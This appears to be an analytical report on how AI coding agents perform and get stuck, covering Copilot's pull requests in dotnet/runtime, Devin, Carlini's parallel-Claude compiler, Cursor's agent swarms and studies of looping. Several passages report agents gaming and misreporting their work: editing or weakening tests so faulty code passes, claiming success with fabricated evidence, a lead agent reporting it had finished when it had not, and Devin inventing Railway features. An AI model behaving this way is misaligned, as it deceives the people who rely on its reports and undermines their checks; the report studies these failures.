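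Toub's comparison between the setup and the model depends on which models are considered. Yuan and colleagues ran seven models in the same harness on the same tasks, and the share solved ranged from 1% to 23%. An instruction file is unlikely to close a gap that large, so Toub's claim can hold only among the fairly capable models his team used. A proper test would give the same tasks to an older and a newer model, each with and without the setup changes, and nobody has done this for dotnet/runtime. The evidence does support the weaker claim that the setup took little effort to fix and the merge rate rose soon afterwards.

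### How much help the merged changes received

Copilot usually made one attempt and then waited for a person. Toub counted the commits made after the first human comment in the 529 merged pull requests with a complete history. The team merged the agent's first version unchanged in 158 of them (29.9%). Another 33.5% needed one to three further commits, and 8.3% needed more than ten.

Those 158 are about a fifth of all the agent pull requests that merged or closed, so an engineer who gave Copilot a task could expect, about one time in five, a change ready to merge without further edits.

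Human developers added commits to 280 (52%) of the agent's 535 merged pull requests. By comparison, only 10.3% of merged human pull requests contained commits from someone other than the author. Toub says the agent's changes often needed a small correction that was quicker to make than to explain.

Merged agent changes also drew more discussion, averaging 16.5 comments against 12.4 for human work. A few very long threads inflate both averages, and the medians were 10 and 7. These counts include the agent's replies and bot messages, so they don't directly measure human effort.

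Toub had Anthropic's Opus 4.6 model sort the human comments on the merged pull requests. About 45% suggested specific edits to the code, and only 1.8% questioned the approach or design. He concludes that Copilot generally understood what people wanted. That's plausible, but reviewers would have closed many pull requests with a bad design, and comments on those weren't included.

### Human commits and the 86% merge rate

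Pull requests that contained human commits had a merge rate of 86%, compared with 55% for those without. Reviewers rarely spend time correcting code that they expect to reject, so the 31-point difference can't be taken as the effect of human help.

Suppose that reviewers look at 100 pull requests and decide straight away that 65 are worth merging. They then commit small edits, such as renaming a variable, to 40 of those 65 and to 5 of the 35 they close. The merge rate is 89% (40 of 45) for pull requests with human commits and 45% (25 of 55) for those without. The edits didn't change any of the decisions, yet this gap is larger than the real one.

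Some of the real gap comes from agent pull requests that nobody reviewed. Toub reports that 112 of these closed automatically. If none contained human commits, which seems likely, leaving them out would raise the 55% to about 73%.

Some changes surely would have failed without human commits. To find out how many, a team could pick promising pull requests at random, let reviewers edit half of them, and have reviewers guide the agent only through comments on the rest.

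### Why pull requests closed

Toub also had Opus 4.6 sort the 253 closed pull requests by why they were closed. The largest group, 112 (44%), expired after 30 days of inactivity with no review. In 16%, the agent had taken the wrong approach, and 13% were replaced by other pull requests. Most of the rest were experiments, rejected designs, or tasks too complex for the agent.

Toub calls the 112 expired pull requests failures of backlog management. Some must have been, but engineers may have let others expire because the code looked poor at a glance. Merging all 112 would have raised the overall merge rate from 67.9% to 82%, so the real share of usable work is probably somewhere between the two.

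Toub also argues that a closed pull request can be useful. In #120638, Copilot implemented a proposal to make .NET reject some odd but valid search patterns. This required changing existing tests, and from those tests Toub learned that the team had allowed the patterns on purpose. He closed the pull request and the issue, and estimated that the agent had saved him several hours of investigation. When he counts outcomes like this as useful, the success rate rises to 73.7%.

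That figure doesn't include the work it took to learn the lessons. The team closed #115826 after 55 commits and 81 review comments, once the discussion showed that the feature wasn't desirable. They might have reached the same conclusion in a short conversation beforehand.

Rejections elsewhere also often have little to do with the code. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with an agent and 91.0% of human ones. Most of the agent rejections were due to circumstances in the project, such as another developer having already made the change.

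### Nine pull requests from one flight

On 6 January 2026, Toub flew across the United States with only his phone. While watching a film, he assigned issues to Copilot and described improvements he wanted. Copilot had opened nine pull requests by the time he landed, and seven of them eventually merged. The nine included the 112-file cleanup and an optimisation with about 300 lines of intricate low-level code.

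He estimates that changes of this complexity take at least 30 to 60 minutes each to review. He had therefore created roughly 5 to 9 hours of work for his colleagues with a few hours of part-time attention on a plane. A week later three of the nine were still open, partly because reviewers hadn't got to them despite his reminders. Longer waits for review are a problem well beyond Microsoft.

The reviewing also falls on a small group. Although 284 people commented on Copilot's pull requests, Toub and one colleague wrote 36% of the human feedback. Toub recognises that the agent would get much less done if its main reviewers burned out.

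In return, the team finished work that had been waiting for years. For 20% of the agent pull requests linked to an issue, the issue was more than two years old. Maintainers had agreed these problems were worth fixing, but nobody had made time for them.

### Longer tasks at OpenAI

Most of Copilot's tasks in .NET were small, and the models behind it have since improved. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, covers more recent and more ambitious work. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that the company estimated would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

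The tasks came from OpenAI's research organisation and included running experiments and solving problems with research infrastructure as well as writing code, so the figure may not apply to routine tickets. A well-specified bug fix of the same length might need less help. OpenAI used another AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and it doesn't explain what counted as an intervention. Changing the request halfway through might count the same as rescuing a failing run.

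OpenAI also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, and that more complex tasks needed more human steering. Its figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out runs that failed even after someone stepped in.

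## What does an agent look like when it works without getting anywhere?

Some runs fail quickly with an error that someone can act on, but a stuck run can stay busy for hours. Computer scientists met this problem in ordinary programs decades ago and called one form of it live-lock. The term is useful for agents too, though it fits some cases better than others.

### Deadlock, live-lock and the single agent

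A program that shares data with others often locks a record before changing it, and the others must wait until it releases the lock. Suppose one billing program has locked a customer's record and needs the invoice, while another has locked the invoice and needs the record. Each waits for the other and neither will ever proceed, which is called a deadlock.

Programmers can try to prevent deadlocks by making each program release its lock when it has waited too long. But if two programs release their locks at the same moment, pause for one second and try again, they collide again, and this can continue indefinitely. This is a live-lock, in which each program keeps changing state in response to the other and neither gets its work done. Edward Ashcroft coined the term in a 1975 paper connected with airline booking systems. The usual fix is to treat the programs differently, for example by letting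 only the one with higher priority retry.

Two agents that keep reversing each other's edits fit this definition well. So would a coding agent and a reviewing agent if every revision led to a new objection. The cure also applies here, since the team can give one agent the final say.

A single stuck agent is closer to a program in an infinite loop than to two agents that keep colliding, because there is no second agent that could back off. The agent does react to its tests, but apart from flaky ones, they return the same result every time they run on the same code. An ordinary program loops forever because it keeps returning to exactly the same state, but an agent's prompt grows with each step. The model therefore rarely receives the same input twice, and an observer can't rule out that its next attempt will get it unstuck.

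Progress is also easier to define for the billing programs, because each succeeds once it holds both records. For an agent working on a ticket, someone has to choose how to measure progress. An agent that reads files for an hour without editing any may be getting closer to the fault or may be lost.

### Repeating one action

*Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, a January 2025 account by a team at the AI company Answer.AI, gives an example. The team asked Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar. Devin tried to extract the papers from the HTML but couldn't get past that step, and the team reported that it eventually "got stuck and went to sleep".

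Answer.AI didn't publish the trajectory, but an invented one might look like this:

1. Download the page and search the HTML for links to papers. Result: no links.
2. Change the search pattern and search again. Result: no links.
3. Download the page again and try a third pattern. Result: no links.
4. Go back to the first pattern with a small correction. Result: no links.

The four commands differ, but all assume that the links are in the downloaded HTML. If the site had instead sent a page asking visitors to prove they were human, no search pattern would have found them.

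An agent can also repeat an action that was sensible the first time. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini's February 2026 account of an experiment at Anthropic, reports that Claude can't tell how much time has passed and, left alone, would spend hours running tests instead of improving the program. Carlini added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell whether its latest edit had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so together they still covered all the files.

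### Two fixes that undo each other

The invoicing company's bug could have produced an alternating run. In this invented version, the new test and the old reminder-email test call the same due-date function for an invoice dated 31 January, but the new test expects 28 February and the old one expects 3 March. The team has told the agent never to edit an existing test.

1. The agent makes the function return 28 February. The new test passes and the reminder test fails.
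2. The agent investigates the reminder failure and restores the old calculation. The reminder test passes and the new test fails.
3. The agent investigates the new failure and makes the function return 28 February.

Every step fixes a real failure, but no version of the function can legitimately pass both tests. In the original story, the agent resolved the conflict by changing the date in the old test, and the senior engineer then had to check whether that change was justified. A rule against editing tests would have spared her that check, but it would also have ruled out the only correct fix. An agent under such a rule needs permission to stop and report that two tests contradict each other.

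The alternation is usually less tidy than this. Near the end of Carlini's project, Claude often broke existing features when it added new ones. He set up continuous integration with stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code, but he reports that new features and bug fixes still frequently broke something else as he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. Such a run can still make progress if it repairs more faults than it introduces. It stops advancing when it introduces as many as it repairs, but a list of completed fixes would look much the same before and after that point.

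### An impossible goal

Answer.AI also asked Devin to put several applications into a single deployment on Railway, a hosting service, so they could share a database for testing. Railway doesn't support this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and made up Railway features.

A run of this kind might begin with a configuration that Railway rejects. The agent guesses at a setting that would permit it, finds that the setting has no effect, and tries another approach. Each failure could mean that the task is impossible or that the agent hasn't yet found the right method, and more attempts can't easily settle which. Someone has to investigate differently, for example by checking Railway's documentation to see whether the configuration is possible at all.

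The person who assigned the task didn't know the answer either. He wrote in the report's appendix that it isn't possible "if I understand correctly". The team recorded the result as inconclusive because the task was ill-defined, so a run that was stuck for more than a day isn't counted among the test's failures.

| Type of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
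| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Modifying an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

None of the nine tasks on existing code succeeded, and most routine tickets are that kind of work. In many of the 14 failures, Devin finished rather than getting stuck, but delivered code that was overcomplicated or didn't work, such as a colour theme for a web page that didn't change the colours.

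An agent can also get stuck on a solvable task because it is looking in the wrong place. One engineer asked Devin why a setup script wasn't forwarding his SSH keys, which are login credentials for a server. The cause was outside the script, but Devin never suggested looking elsewhere. The engineer had wrongly guessed that the script was at fault, and asking about it helped confine Devin's search.

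Devin succeeded at three of Answer.AI's 20 tasks, or 15%. This is close to the 13.86% of GitHub issues that its maker claimed at launch it could resolve in a benchmark called SWE-bench. The tasks were different, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but Answer.AI's result was less of an outlier than the publicity around Devin suggested.

### What later figures say about Devin

The test is now almost two years old. In *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which covers the agent's first eighteen months, Cognition said that Devin had merged hundreds of thousands of pull requests, and rated it "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* gives the company's figures for 2026, including $492 million in annualised revenue and a tenfold growth in use by large organisations. These are all Cognition's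 own claims. They show that many companies use Devin, but not how often it fails.

Outside measurements of how often Devin's pull requests are accepted vary widely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) estimated that a Devin pull request had a 43.0% probability of being merged, the lowest of the agents it compared, although the difference from Copilot could be due to chance. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* found that maintainers accepted 61.6% of 2,252 Devin pull requests, counting only closed ones that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on.

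The most recent figure comes from Amplifying, which tracks agents' activity on public GitHub. It reports that 70.4% of Devin's pull requests (58,822 of 83,590) from 24 August to 18 October 2026 were merged, up from 60.3% for 22 June to 16 August in an earlier copy of its page. Devin may have improved, but its users also changed. The two samples of recent pull requests each contained about 12,600, but the number of people who opened them fell from 1,756 to 1,220. Heavy users therefore accounted for more of the later sample, and they may have been better at choosing tasks. The merges are also weak evidence of quality, because only 4.9% of merged pull requests in the earlier period had a review record on GitHub.

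Devin's 15% and 70% figures aren't comparable, because a merge rate counts only the runs that open a pull request. A run that spends a day on an impossible deployment and never opens one doesn't lower the rate, so none of these figures shows whether Devin still gets stuck in this way.

### Repeated prompting that yields almost nothing

In dotnet/runtime pull request #120640, a person kept the work going. The aim was to improve test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests actually run, for a library that handles encryption and signatures in XML files. According to Toub's account for Microsoft, the exchange with Copilot went roughly as follows:

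| Request | Coverage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Analyse the gaps and get as close to 100% as possible | 71.8% |
| This still needs much better coverage | 74.7% |
| Keep going until you reach 90% | 74.9% |
| Please continue | 74.9% |
| Focus on error paths | 75.1% |

Toub doesn't give the coverage before the first request, so we don't know how much that request added. The next request added 2.9 percentage points, and the last three together added 0.4. At that rate, reaching 90% would have taken more than 100 further requests.

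Copilot got stuck differently from Devin on Railway. It added some tests and stopped, and a harness would have recorded five runs that ended normally. The lack of progress is visible only across the whole series. A person kept the loop going by asking again, so a limit on the length of each run wouldn't have ended it.

Toub gives the exchange as an example of laziness, which he defines as doing the minimum that satisfies a request. That explanation fits the first few rounds. An unreachable target could also explain the later ones, because some of the remaining quarter of the code may have been impossible to run on the agent's Linux machine. Toub's account doesn't settle this. Asking the agent to list the untested lines, and why each was still untested, would have been useful before asking a third time.

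A user can lose more time when the results keep looking promising. An engineer at Answer.AI wanted an application to check what users typed against values in a database. He worked through Devin's attempts for several hours, gave up, and wrote the feature himself in about 90 minutes. Each further request may have seemed reasonable, since the next correction was always likely to be quicker than starting again, but together the attempts took longer than writing the feature himself.

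Software can also take over the person's part. Carlini wrote a short script that started a new Claude session whenever the last one ended, which had the same effect as repeatedly typing "please continue". The script had no stopping condition, although Claude once accidentally shut it down along with itself.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

Carlini ran that script for 16 agents at once. Their task was to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The result can compile Linux, one of the largest C programs in use.

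Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and sent its changes to a shared one. To claim a task, it wrote a small file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control system rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent moved on to a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

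Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, which was a single enormous task. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini says having 16 agents didn't help, but he doesn't say whether the compiler stopped improving or improved only as fast as it would have with one agent. If it stopped, this was a live-lock in the original sense, with every agent busy and undoing another's work.

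Carlini ended the stall by changing the test. GCC, an established C compiler, could already compile the kernel correctly. He wrote a harness that compiled most of the kernel's files, picked at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it didn't, the harness could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again. With one faulty file among 64, switching half of the remaining candidates each time would identify it in six builds.

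Because each agent tested a different selection of files, each found a different bug, and their fixes no longer conflicted. Some bugs appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, so Carlini also had to search for such pairs.

The method needs a program that already gives the right answer. Most bug tickets don't come with one, but migrations and refactorings often do, because the old version of the code can serve as the reference. A team could divide a migration or refactoring among several agents in the same way.

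### Locks and equal roles at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor and coding agents, had run into similar problems with larger groups of agents. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes an early design in which all agents had equal status. They shared one file that showed what each agent was doing, and an agent had to lock the file before updating it.

Agents held the lock for too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others tried to take a lock they already had. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. The work still advanced, so this was mostly a queue rather than a live-lock. An agent that failed without releasing the lock could have caused something closer to a deadlock.

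Cursor next let agents read the file freely and rejected an update only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. That reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin describes long periods of churn without progress. Every agent could choose its own work, and none was responsible for finishing a large task.

Giving the agents separate roles ended this second stall. Planners examined the code and created tasks, and workers completed one task each without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue, and the next cycle started fresh. With this arrangement, hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

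Cursor took several attempts to get the roles right. *Towards self-driving codebases*, a later account by Lin, describes a version in which a single lead agent planned, supervised, merged changes and decided when to stop. It would go idle at random, do the workers' jobs itself, or report that it had finished when it hadn't. Cursor also tried an agent that checked all changes before they joined the shared code, but removed it because hundreds of workers were waiting for it.

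Cursor ran into Carlini's problem too. When it required every commit to be entirely correct, one typing error could halt the whole group, and many agents would try to fix it at once and overwrite each other's work. Cursor then chose to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, assuming another agent would soon fix them. Lin suggests a final clean-up on a separate branch before release.

Carlini had instead made his checks stricter. Each choice makes sense for the fault it addressed. Strict checks stop agents from breaking finished work, but with hundreds of agents they can also make one small error a problem for all of them. Cursor could be lenient because nobody was going to use its browser. A company whose customers depend on the main branch would have to keep broken versions out of it.

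### What a supervisor sees

A supervisor often sees only that an agent is active, what it has cost so far, and the status messages it posts. With those three signals, the patterns would probably look like this:

| Pattern | Activity | Cost | Status messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action repeated | Steady | Keeps rising | Another attempt at the same step |
| Two fixes that undo each other | Steady, with many edits | Keeps rising | A fix that really worked, each time |
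| An impossible goal | Steady and varied | Keeps rising | New ideas, perhaps based on features that don't exist |
| Repeated prompting | Short bursts | Small for each request | Finished, each time |
| Several agents overwriting each other | Very high | Rises with the number of agents | Many bugs fixed |
| Several agents waiting for a lock | Low, though all are running | Rises slowly | Waiting, or nothing new |

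A healthy run could produce almost any row of this table. Cost is especially uninformative, because the harness sends a longer prompt at every step whether or not the agent is making progress. When the supervisor prompts the agent repeatedly, the largest expense may be the supervisor's time, which isn't on the bill.

Accurate status messages can still mislead. In the invoicing example, the agent could truthfully post "fixed the failing reminder test" three times, and a supervisor would have to notice that it was the same test each time. The impossible goal may be the hardest to recognise, because an agent that tries a new approach every half hour looks like a persistent engineer working on a difficult problem.

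High activity can be a sign that an agent is getting nowhere. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (July 2026) describes a comparison in which Cursor's old and new systems, both using the model Grok 4.5, each tried to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. The old system made 68,000 commits in about two hours, roughly 70 times the pace of the new one, so it would have looked far more productive on a chart of commits.

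It had also run into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, cases in which agents had made incompatible changes to the same code. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of them. Cursor paused the run in under two hours. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of a test suite that the agents hadn't been told about.

Some of the old system's conflicts may have come from planners that didn't know about each other and built the same component twice. Lin also describes planners that did know about each other and still made conflicting changes back and forth to the same files, which is the alternating pattern with two parties. In the new system, agents record design decisions in shared documents, and a separate agent reconciles contradictory ones. Another neutral agent settles merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the competing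 change or abandon their own. Both measures resemble the classic cure for live-lock because one party decides and the others stop competing.

In a January 2026 interview with the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, Lin said that the old design had divided the work on the browser project so well that most commits had no merge conflicts. A different task and a different model were evidently enough to change that. Cursor had also wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite comparison, but replaced it after runaway spirals that it hadn't seen with any other model. Cursor said it had no time to adjust the prompts, so the published results may leave out the worst stalls.

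Lin's team could judge its runs partly because it had an independent score for the finished database. But some runs scored low for hours while they built broad foundations, then improved sharply, so a supervisor who stopped every run with a flat score would have stopped some of the successful ones.

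## Why do agents repeat themselves, and how often does it happen?

Several research groups have examined hundreds or thousands of trajectories to find out what usually causes agents to get stuck and how often it happens, which a few striking cases, such as Devin's day on Railway, can't show. The best-supported explanation is that the agent gets something wrong early and then keeps building on the mistake. Other explanations are plausible, but most of the evidence for them is indirect or comes from tasks much simpler than coding.

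### Earlier mistakes in the prompt

A language model generates its next action by continuing the text in its prompt, and a stuck agent's prompt is full of its own failed attempts. Those attempts might make another failure more likely.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models were more likely to make mistakes when the prompt already contained mistakes, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. The task was very simple. At each turn, a model had to look up a number and add it to a running total. Gemma3 12B stayed accurate for longer when it could see only its most recent turns. Telling models to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

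A later paper on long tasks, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), summarises the earlier result as showing that self-conditioning did not depend on model size and did not occur when the models reasoned before answering. Many coding agents now use models that reason first, so self-conditioning may affect them much less.

Even where the effect occurs, it explains only part of looping, because a stuck agent often repeats the same mistake, while a model that gets two sums wrong has made two different ones. It is still a conjecture that failed fixes in the prompt lead a coding agent to try similar ones.

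The remedy wouldn't transfer easily either. To continue a running total, a model needs only the last total, but an agent fixing a bug needs a record of the fixes it has already tried. If the harness hid the failed fixes, the agent might repeat them.

### Forgotten attempts

Compaction can accidentally leave a failed fix out of its summary, and the agent may then try that fix again. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

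Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, describe a failure they call context amnesia, in which an agent loses track of its goal or its own edits during a long run. Some agents tried to edit a file by searching for original text that they had already changed. In another run, an agent correctly identified a database error, hit an unrelated setup problem, and then lost track of what it was looking for. The researchers don't say whether compaction played any part.

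Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, examined 3,864 user-reported bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They attributed 38 of these (1.0%) to compaction errors, which they define as compaction removing critical information. They don't report how many of the 38 led an agent to repeat work.

None of these studies compared ordinary compaction with compaction that always keeps a list of failed fixes. A team could settle this fairly easily by running the same long tasks both ways and counting the repeated attempts.

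### The same command and the same result

*DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop narrowly. If *a*ₜ is the tool call at step *t* and *o*ₜ is the result it returned, then step *t* is a repeat when

(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ) = (*a*ₛ, *o*ₛ) for some earlier step *s*,

ignoring differences in formatting. Because the agent has already seen this result from this call, the step adds no new information.

In the paper's example, a small model had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It had one tool to find an unvisited server and another to mark that server as visited. The agent ran the search three times without marking anything, so it got the same coordinates each time. The result was correct, but it didn't show that the agent had skipped a step.

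*ProcCtrlBench* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents work rather than what they produce, gives a similar explanation for code. It says agents often reopen the same part of a file or rerun nearly identical searches because they can't tell whether the previous call answered their question. This explanation is an interpretation of the behaviour. The benchmark sensibly exempts some repeats, such as rerunning a test after editing the code.

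Some evidence suggests that varied feedback can reduce repetition. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a model controlled an agent in an environment, and moderate noise in the agent's observations was associated with fewer repeated action sequences and more successes. Conditions with more loops also had lower success rates (a correlation of −0.69). Perhaps the noise kept the agent from receiving exactly the same input each time. But this is a correlation from a task without code, and a coding agent would do better with a more informative test than a noisier one.

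### A wrong diagnosis that the agent keeps

The most detailed evidence comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents working on the command line. It used 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that tests only the final state of the machine. Seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, tried each task in three harnesses, producing 1,794 complete runs, of which 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for what went wrong, and two people checked every failed run.

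The labels mark three points in a failed run: the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7 and had passed the point of no recovery by about step 12. The first visible sign typically came around step 16, so the agent usually worked for about ten steps after the error before its output showed a problem.

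In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository. At step 2, its command to move into the repository's folder failed without printing an error. The agent assumed the command had worked and spent the next 20 steps setting up and writing the site in the wrong place. The work appeared to be progressing until step 23, when the agent tried to record the changes and the version control system returned an error saying the folder wasn't a repository.

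Zhao and colleagues classified 58% of the decisive errors as cases where the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. The largest group, 31% of the total, was false premises, which are assumptions the agent never checked. In another 33%, the agent lacked the knowledge or skill, and the environment caused most of the rest.

An agent can also repeat itself because it is working from a false premise. One agent had to create a shared folder and began its command with sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights. The command failed with a message that sudo couldn't be found. This meant only that sudo wasn't installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. Its next three commands also used sudo and produced the same message. It then created the folder in its own home directory with the correct access rights, but failed the task because the folder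 was in the wrong place.

The researchers also recorded what each agent mostly did after the point from which it never recovered:

| Main behaviour | Failed runs | Wasted steps | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Kept repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Ran checks that couldn't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
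| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The second and third rows come closest to a stuck run, and together they make up 39% of the failed runs and 68% of the wasted steps. Repairing the wrong problem was more common than plain repetition and wasted more steps. Agents that did this noticed that something was wrong and tried reasonable fixes, but for a fault that wasn't the cause.

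Steps can be called "wasted" only in hindsight. Every failed run has some point after which the agent didn't recover, because otherwise it would have succeeded. Zhao and colleagues note that they observed no recovery but can't show that it was impossible. Some of these agents might have found the answer with more steps.

Of the 610 successful runs, 71% (about 433) contained at least one error that the agent corrected. That figure leaves out runs in which the agent never corrected its error, so it isn't a recovery rate. If errors occurred in those 433 runs and in all 1,184 failed ones, about 27% of the runs with an error ended in success. The median successful recovery took 5 steps, compared with 12 for unsuccessful attempts.

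Error signals appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, so missing feedback doesn't seem to account for most of the difference between them. But agents responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the failed runs, since half of them had at most one step between the decisive error and the point of no recovery. Even so, it suggests that agents often carry on despite evidence against their diagnosis.

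### Failures with an older model

Liu and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with an earlier generation of agents. They studied three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 checked bug-fixing tasks from Python projects. Two were agents that chose their own next step, and the third followed a fixed sequence of stages. The researchers spent about 620 hours reading the recorded runs for 150 tasks that at least one tool had failed.

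They found 342 failures and sorted them by stage. The tool could look in the wrong part of the code, write a bad repair, or go wrong while testing and revising the repair. Within these three stages they distinguished 25 specific types, and three of them concern an agent whose revisions stop helping:

- In non-progressive iteration, the agent keeps editing the same piece of code with only trivial differences, such as a renamed variable.
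- In blind strategy switching, it drops one approach for an unrelated one after each failure and never builds on what it learned.
- In validation retreat, it changes the test to suit its faulty code.

Testing and revision errors occurred in 49.1% of OpenHands's failed tasks and 51.7% of the other agent's. For OpenHands, the share rose from 27% on easy tasks to 64% on hard ones. The paper doesn't give a separate share for unproductive iteration. These figures are upper limits for it, because they also include cases where the agent failed to run the tests at all or misread the results.

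The researchers attributed about 65% of failures to flawed reasoning, 25% to missing knowledge and 10% to trouble with the environment. In their account, flawed reasoning leads the agent to stick with a failing approach and produces the repetitive loops. They later added a supervising agent to interrupt such runs. The proportions loosely resemble Zhao's, but the two studies used different categories, so comparing them can't show whether newer models get stuck for different reasons.

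An agent can also find the right file and still fail because it misdiagnoses the problem. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines 12 tasks that all 19 agents in the study failed, although each needed ten or fewer changed lines in a single file. The best agents found the correct file every time and edited it in 10 of the 12 tasks. In 10 of the 12, they failed because they chose the wrong part of the program to change or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

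One of these bugs was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, a chart's resolution setting doubled each time it was saved and reloaded, from 200 to 400 to 800. The best agent worked on this for 61 steps and edited four files that control how charts appear on screen. The maintainers fixed it with three lines in the code that saves the chart. The agent's change addressed a real part of the problem and its own tests passed, so it had little reason to look elsewhere.

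### Do longer runs fail more often?

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that failed runs were longer than successful ones for all 19 agents they studied, as one would expect if agents often get stuck before they fail. The agents combined 14 models with 8 harnesses, and the study covered 9,374 of their trajectories on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs were between 14.0% and 111.9% longer, depending on the agent. An earlier study by Majgaonkar and colleagues found a similar range, from 12.6% to 82.5%.

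But difficult tasks both take longer and fail more often, so this pattern would appear even if no agent ever got stuck. The invented figures below show how:

| Tasks | Successful runs | Average steps | Failed runs | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard | 20 | 55 | 80 | 50 |
| All | 100 | 28.6 | 100 | 44 |

Across all tasks, failed runs are 54% longer than successful ones. But successful runs are 10% longer on both the easy tasks and the hard ones. The overall comparison reverses because most failures come from hard tasks, where every run is long.

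Successful runs also tended to be longer in the real data. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared successes and failures on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. Successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6, and the successful runs were longer on 263 of the tasks (63%).

This doesn't show that extra steps help an agent succeed. Each agent tried each task only once, so comparing runs on the same task means comparing different agents. The stronger ones may simply read more code and run more tests. To find out how run length relates to success for a particular agent, researchers would have to run that agent many times on the same task.

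A run's length can be a poor indicator of whether the agent is stuck. Two agents working on the same bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, each took 32 steps. One, using the model Kimi K2, read the code first, tried several patches that failed, and then found one that passed its test. The other, using GPT-4, edited the code at the first step and alternated between patches and errors until it stopped. Halfway through, both runs would have contained failed patches, and the successful one would have looked partly stuck.

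Among the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more tasks (correlation 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). This fits the idea that agents often fail because they act on a diagnosis they haven't checked. But the agents that edited immediately tended to use weaker models, so making them edit later might not help much on its own.

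Of the 500 tasks in the study, 55 were not solved by any agent. These made up 11% of the tasks and took 12.4% of the computing, so on average each used only about 15% more computing than the other tasks. If agents usually kept going until something stopped them, the difference should have been much larger. However, limits in the harnesses may have cut off some of the longest runs.

### Programs that allow endless loops

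When a model doesn't stop by itself, the harness has to end the run. For *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 6,549 Python projects on GitHub that use language models as agents. They scanned for loops that could keep calling a model or tool, or keep adding to the model's prompt, without an effective limit. The scan found 74 possible faults, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects, by reading the code.

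One of the confirmed faults was in a virtual assistant published by the chip company NVIDIA. When the model returns an empty reply, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output." to the conversation and calls the model again. Nothing limits the number of retries. If the model kept returning empty replies, the program would keep making paid calls, each with a longer prompt than the last.

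Retries without a limit were the most common pattern, with 17 cases. In another 16, the model could keep requesting tools, and in 14, several agents could keep exchanging messages. The popular software kits for building agents provide limits, but developers can leave them out, switch them off, or put them in the wrong place. Suppose an agent may take at most 20 turns, but a second program evaluates its work and restarts it after every failure. Each run stops at the limit, but the number of restarts is unlimited, and ten of them would allow about 200 turns.

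A limit can also apply only to the outer loop. Stripe's rule, for example, caps CI at two rounds but doesn't limit the edits and local tests between them.

The affected projects are 0.7% of those that Hou and colleagues scanned. That figure counts faulty programs, and there are several reasons why it can't stand in for the frequency of stuck runs:

- A program that could loop forever may never do so. The researchers confirmed the faults by reading the code, and they didn't need to observe an endless run.
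- A program with a sound limit can still have stuck runs. If the limit is 200 steps, an agent can waste all 200.
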